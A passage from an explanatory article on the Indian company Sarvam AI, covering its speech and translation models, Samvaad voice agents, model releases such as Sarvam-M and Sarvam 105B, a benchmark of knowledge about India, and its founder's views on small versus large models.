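Sarvam sold the speech and translation models separately through its APIs, so developers could build that kind of combination. Saaras turned Indian speech directly into English text, while Saarika transcribed it in the original language. Bulbul read text aloud in six voices, including "Meera", which Sarvam described as professional, and "Pavithra", which it called dramatic.

Mayura translated text in a formal or a colloquial style. In colloquial Hindi it kept words such as "judiciary", "review" and "power" in English, as many speakers do. Sarvam's samples show that free translation can capture the meaning of an idiom but can also change what a text says. Given "She's the GOAT when it comes to baking", where GOAT means "greatest of all time", another model translated "GOAT" as the animal. Mayura correctly conveyed the praise for her skill, but added that her cakes were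 wonderful, which was not in the original. In a legal passage, where such a change matters more than it might in a customer chat, Mayura turned a "gross case" of arbitrariness or unfairness into a "clear" one.

Besides drafting and research, A1, the tool for lawyers, could black out confidential passages and extract data from files.

### Shuka

Shuka answers spoken questions without first transcribing them. This removes a step from the usual chain of models and keeps transcription errors from reaching the language model.

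Sarvam made it by connecting the audio encoder from Saaras, which turns speech into lists of numbers, to Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model. Between them, Sarvam added a projector, a small network of about 60 million parameters that converts the encoder's output into a form Llama can process.

The encoder produces 100 sets of numbers for each second of sound. Shuka groups these in eights, and the projector turns each group into one "audio token", which makes 12.5 tokens a second. A ten-second question therefore takes 125 tokens in any language. This avoids the large number of tokens that Llama's own tokenizer uses for Telugu or Odia text, at least for the question.

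Sarvam trained only the projector, less than 1 per cent of the whole, and left the other parameters unchanged. The training had three phases:

| Phase | Audio | What Shuka had to write | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English sentences | Transcripts | 35 |
| 2 | English and Hindi sentences | English transcripts, with the Hindi translated into English | 100 |
| 3 | English and Hindi questions | Answers in English | 30 |

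For the third phase, Sarvam AI gave Llama written versions of the questions and used its replies as the correct answers. The projector learned to make a spoken question produce the reply that Llama would give to a typed one. This training did not give Llama any new knowledge about India. Sarvam AI had trained the projector only on English and Hindi, but Shuka could handle languages such as Tamil because the encoder had already learned them.

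The hours in the table add up to 165, but Sarvam also said it had used less than 100 hours of audio. It may have used some recordings in more than one phase.

At the launch, Sarvam claimed that Shuka was more accurate than frontier models. Its evidence was its own test of 100 spoken samples in each of ten Indian languages. Shuka clearly beat Llama 3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but those models were given transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, instead of the recordings, so Whisper's transcription errors counted against them. Giving GPT-4o transcripts from Sarvam's own recogniser would have made the comparison of the language models fairer.

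Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro did process the recordings directly. Sarvam said only that Shuka "holds its own overall" against them and did especially well in Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada and Marathi. The test therefore supports the narrower claim that Shuka was better than a chain built on Whisper and competitive with Gemini. Sarvam published the test recordings, so other researchers can check the result.

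Shuka also depended heavily on American work. Sarvam called the encoder its own but said it used the design of OpenAI's Whisper. The company's configuration file for Shuka lists Whisper large-v2. Kumar told Meta that producing Shuka without an openly available Llama would have taken "a great deal." He added that government departments and regulated industries could run Shuka on their own premises.

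Sarvam later moved to a newer model, Sarvam Audio, trained on 22 Indian languages, as Business Today (2026) reported.

### Samvaad

In June 2025 Sarvam introduced Samvaad, a platform on which businesses could build, test and run agents in 11 Indian languages. Sarvam later added voice and chat agents on WhatsApp, where customers could switch between talking and typing in the same thread, according to Pandey in *Sarvam’s Samvaad Voice, Chat AI Agents Hit WhatsApp in 11 Indian Languages*. In a demonstration, two Sarvam employees ordered a desk in Hindi.

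At first, the platform mainly served large customers such as the lender Tata Capital. In June 2026, cioNetworks' *Sarvam AI Plans Public Rollout of Voice AI Platform Samvaad* reported that Sarvam would replace the waiting list with open sign-up. Businesses now use the agents to chase overdue loans, recover abandoned shopping carts and answer questions about village council services. Agents can transfer callers to a human only in enterprise deployments, although Sarvam tells developers who build their own phone bots to set up human transfer first.

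Usage has grown quickly by Sarvam's count. Republic Bharat (2026) reported in February that Samvaad was handling more than a million minutes a day. Sarvam put the total at over 325 million conversations in August, and Sarvam AI's *Voice agents that sound human and deliver results* gave a figure of over 350 million by November. The company does not define a conversation, and its agents also make outbound calls, some of which reach voicemail. Sarvam gives the response time as under 500 milliseconds but does not say whether this includes the telephone network or the wait to confirm that the caller has finished speaking.

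## How the launch was received, and how Kumar's position changed

Rai's Bloomberg report on the launch was about cheap voice bots and did not mention Sarvam 2B. It included a prediction from Sarvam investor Vinod Khosla that such bots could reach a billion people, but it also showed that several Indian companies were already in the market Sarvam was entering.

### Rival voice companies

Gnani AI, which Samsung backs, was handling millions of voice conversations a day for banks, insurers and car makers. Its bots asked would-be borrowers about their finances and worked out whether they qualified for a loan. A Harley-Davidson leasing company in California also used them to talk to Spanish-speaking customers. CoRover supplied voice bots in 14 Indian languages to the state railway corporation and a regional police force. In the month of Sarvam's launch, its Ask Disha bot began booking and paying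 for train tickets entirely by voice. Haloocom used its bot to help screen job candidates.

These rivals also shared some of Sarvam's ideas. CoRover's chief executive, Ankush Sabharwal, told Rai that India needed agents that could both give information and perform tasks. Ganesh Gopalan of Gnani said AI built for specific uses and languages was more accurate, cheaper to run and less likely to make things up. Sarvam stood out more for training its own language model and publishing the parameters than for its view of what Indian businesses wanted.

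Inc42 mostly repeated the company's announcement, including the doubtful claim that Sarvam 2B was the first Indian model of its kind. Its comment on the launch came from Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, which had invested in Sarvam. But Inc42 added the useful point that Sarvam, which people had expected to compete with model builders such as Krutrim, Meta and OpenAI, would now compete with application makers too. Some of those application makers were potential customers for Sarvam's APIs, so they might hesitate to depend on a supplier that could sell a rival product.

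### Safety concerns

Rai noted that voice products had raised safety concerns elsewhere. OpenAI had delayed its voice product, warned that users could become emotionally reliant on it, and taken steps to prevent impersonation. Rai reported no such problems with Sarvam's agents. Callers are unlikely to grow attached to an agent that books dental appointments, but the risk is greater with a devotional app such as Sri Mandir, because people may turn to it when they are ill or grieving.

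Bulbul had only ready-made voices at launch, which made it less useful for impersonation than software that clones a particular person's voice. Voice cloning reached the Indian market later. Gnani unveiled a model that could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026).

Sarvam reported no safety evaluation in its launch announcement or on the model card. Sarvam AI's *sarvam 2b v0.5* (2024), another copy of the card, states that the checkpoint had not undergone any post-training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so anyone who built a product on Sarvam 2B would have had to do this themselves.

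### What developers thought

In Analytics India Magazine, Pandey asked whether Sarvam 2B was good enough for Indian developers, but welcomed the likely end of "Indic Llama Garbaggio", the article's term for the many Indian-language adaptations of Meta's Llama. Sarvam's own OpenHathi was one of these, and Shuka also used Llama.

Public accounts from Sarvam 2B users are hard to find, so benchmark tests remain the best outside evidence about the model. Developers commented a little more on Sarvam's later models. One developer, in *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM*, found the model responded quickly through the API. In March 2026, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News praised Sarvam's audio models but could not find a clear price for the chat model.

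A longer-term doubt was whether a specialist in Indian languages could keep its lead. OpenAI or Google could generate synthetic Indian text as Sarvam had, and spread the cost over far more customers. Once their models handled Odia and Assamese well, a bank would have less reason to buy from Sarvam. But a global company might not bother with the smaller languages, and some customers are required to keep their data in India. Mohapatra told Business Today in 2026 that such requirements could help Sarvam in banking and government. Large companies would still test its products against those of global providers, and Mohapatra said that "these are not default wins".

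### Sarvam-M and its 23 downloads

In April 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam to develop the country's first sovereign large language model under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that gives companies cheaper access to computing. A month later the company released Sarvam-M, which had 24 billion parameters and handled ten Indian languages. It was based on Mistral's open model Mistral Small.

Sarvam openly described its work in *Sarvam-M* as post-training an existing model. It fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training reinforces the successful attempts. But many people had expected an Indian model, and the release came so soon after the government's announcement that they could easily mistake it for one.

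Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, pointed out that Sarvam-M had only 23 downloads in its first two days. Das called this "embarrassing" compared with the roughly 200,000 downloads in a month for Dia, a speech model by two Korean students, and argued that nobody was asking for a slightly better Indic model of this size. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* reports the dispute, but elsewhere puts Dia's downloads at just over 160,000.

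Dia had far more downloads than Sarvam-M, even after correcting for the unfair comparison of two days with a month. At its early rate, Sarvam-M would have had about 345 downloads in a month, against at least 160,000 for Dia. A stronger objection to the comparison is that Dia has only 1.6 billion parameters, so many more people could run it at home. Download counts also leave out anyone who used Sarvam-M through the company's website or API.

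Sarvam's defenders gave several explanations. The investor Pratyush Chaudhury said Indian companies had trouble getting advanced chips and that Indian languages made up less than 0.01 per cent of public training data, though Vaidya and colleagues gave a far higher figure for Hindi alone. Shortages of chips and data make models hard to build in India, but they don't explain why developers ignored a finished one. Raj Kunkolienkar, a start-up founder, blamed poor publicity and said Sarvam should show what the model could do for people, such as helping the elderly use technology. Amit Vyas, an AI entrepreneur, suggested that many Indians prefer to use English online. If Vyas is right, this is a more serious problem for Sarvam than a slow first weekend, because its business depends on demand for Indian languages.

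Sarvam-M also lacks much of the efficiency that Sarvam had promoted in 2024. With Mistral's tokenizer, an Odia word takes about 18 tokens, and each token passes through 24 billion parameters. By the earlier formula, Sarvam-M needs about 74 times as much computing per Odia word as Sarvam 2B.

Sarvam kept its plans broad despite the criticism. Shouvik Das reported in *Sarvam AI Charts Full-Stack Future With Model, Apps* (June 2025) that Kumar and the investors wanted to follow the big technology companies by selling both models and applications.

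### Two larger models, trained from scratch

Sarvam presented its next language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The models, named for their billions of parameters, support 22 Indian languages. This time, the company trained the models from scratch in India, with a core team of about 15 people and 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, four times as many chips as it used for Sarvam-1.

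Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Sarvam's 30B and 105B models both scored higher than Sarvam-M. According to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the 105B model also beat DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Tau 2 Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks as an agent.

Both new models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation by using only some of the parameters for each token. Sarvam 105B uses about 10.3 billion per token, roughly four times as many as Sarvam 2B but fewer than half as many as Sarvam-M. It still needs enough memory to store all 105 billion parameters. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes, compared with about 5 for Sarvam 2B. Sarvam had also designed a new tokenizer for Indian scripts.

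Sarvam AI said in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it had optimised the models for hardware ranging from top-end chips to laptops. Sarvam 30B was already powering Samvaad.

### A test of knowledge about India

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Sarvam 30B and five other models on facts about India. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions from school textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and then to check them. Three people reviewed the questions that passed and removed 20 to 25 per cent. The final 3,471 questions cover nine subjects, and each has an answer of one to five words. One asks for the oldest football tournament in India (the Durand Cup).

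The models had to answer from memory. A smaller Google model, Gemma 3 12B, marked the answers and accepted alternative spellings. On the English questions the scores were:

| Model | Correct answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.1 |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 |

Gemini's score may be inflated because Gemini generated the questions. Sarvam 30B is better compared with Gemma 4 31B, which has a similar number of parameters and is also free to download. Gemma led in every subject, by 3.7 points in science and 21.5 in art.

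An Indian specialist might be expected to catch up in Indian languages, but it fell further behind. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the questions, and Jain and colleagues gave them to both models:

| Language | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam 30B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.2 | 48.7 | 13.5 |
| Gujarati | 58.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| Marathi | 60.7 | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 38.6 | 28.3 |

The paper has results for six more Indian languages, but some of those figures look wrong. For instance, it lists Gemma's score on the 153 commercial questions in Assamese as 70.1 per cent, but 107 correct answers would be 69.9 per cent and 108 would be 70.6.

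The marking could have favoured Gemma, because the judge came from the same family of models. To check for this in English, Jain and colleagues counted only answers that contained the exact expected words, and Gemma still led by 37.3 per cent to 27.7 per cent. They did not repeat the check in Indian languages, where the judge also marked an answer wrong if it was in a different language from the question. Translation errors may have lowered some scores, but they would not easily explain why Gemma did better in Hindi than in English while Sarvam did ten points worse.

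Gemma 4 31B is also not a mixture of experts and needs more computing than Sarvam 30B, so Jain and colleagues do not attribute the gap to training data alone. The test is also weak evidence of how well Sarvam 30B would work in a voice agent, which can look up facts in a company's documents. But it shows that a general-purpose model can answer questions about India far more accurately than a specialized model of similar size, even in Hindi.

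### Kumar on small models and frugality

Kumar objected to the phrase "small language model country" during the week of the summit. Mishra reports the remark in a short summary of a Moneycontrol article and includes little of Kumar's reasoning. Kumar said the technology industry had spent years asking whether India could build foundational systems at all, and that this question was now settled.

In another interview, *Sarvam AI can train competitive models* (Padmanabhan, 2026), Kumar said that Sarvam had trained useful models with far fewer resources than people had thought necessary, and that the cost of building them was falling. He said that, as a result, no small group of companies would control the technology. He still called India "a voice-first nation" and said the goal was to make AI accessible to all.

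In Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India*, Kumar distinguished frugality from *jugaad*, a Hindi word for an improvised workaround. He was happy for Sarvam to be known for using resources efficiently, but not for cutting corners. The interviewer had just mentioned OpenAI head Sam Altman's suggestion that India should perhaps not try to build such models. Kumar's objection to the "small" label makes sense as a reply to people who expected little of India, and it doesn't rule out using small models where they work well.

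Raghavan took a similar view. He said in Outlook Business' *If we're not ambitious, we'll only build small things* that he wanted to show that India could produce world-class models. But he also told Business Today that smaller, more efficient models would matter because they save energy.

Some people outside the company continued to argue for small models. Jaspreet Bindra, founder of AI & Beyond, told Business Today that models that work offline could be far more relevant to India than large general ones. Bindra also thought Indians sometimes took "too much pride in frugality", and that teams like Sarvam's could do much more with proper funding. Shaastra reported that during the debate over the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, some people wanted India to prioritize small models of its own.

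### The trillion-parameter plan

At its first developer conference, in July 2026, Sarvam announced that it was training a model with more than a trillion parameters. Kumar said it would arrive within six months and compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. The headline of Kanchwala's article *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* advertises a price five times lower than global rivals', but the prices in the article are for Sarvam 105B. Sarvam had not released the new model by early December 2026, though its target date was not until the end of January.

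Meanwhile, Sarvam kept improving its cheaper models. On 22 November it released Sarvam-105B-1711, which can run on a single graphics card. Sarvam placed it in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's low-cost models. Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that, by Sarvam's own results, it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0. Faisal (2026) reported in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* that it cost less than a fifth as much. Kumar also promised models for phones and other small devices within two weeks.

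Sarvam faced criticism that month over Token Factory, a service that runs eight models on computers in India. Six of the models are Chinese, and critics said a company with government support should be building Indian models instead. Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the chips for the service privately, and that many Indian businesses needed fast responses and data that stayed in the country. This fits the company's 2024 idea of sovereignty, which allowed for foreign technology.

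### A reversal, or the same aim with more computing power?

Sarvam kept building small models. *India's Sovereign Large Language Model* sets out the company's 2025 plan for the government, which included a Large model for advanced reasoning, a Small one for real-time applications and an Edge one for compact tasks on devices. Sarvam also had more resources by 2026. It raised $234 million that June, compared with $41 million in 2023. Raghavan said the company could not have built its February models without the IndiaAI Mission's support.

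Extra money for training does not, however, lower the cost of running each conversation, which was the basis of the original argument for small models. Mixture of experts lowers it somewhat by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used the same share as Sarvam 105B, each token would still pass through about 98 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as in Sarvam 2B. The share may be smaller, but the model is clearly not meant for cheap telephone calls. Sarvam has therefore kept its 2024 argument for using small models in everyday services, but dropped the idea that India can leave the largest models to others.

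Sarvam's plans changed more clearly than Kumar's own views, since his main goal in 2026 was still access for every Indian.

By then, Kumar also had a security reason for wanting powerful models. "This is a weapon system now," Kumar said of AI in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. Kumar wanted India to build a "defence layer" against hostile users of AI and to speed up its own AI development, but warned that things could go wrong without regulation. Two months earlier, Kumar had named cybersecurity as one of four uses for the trillion-parameter model.
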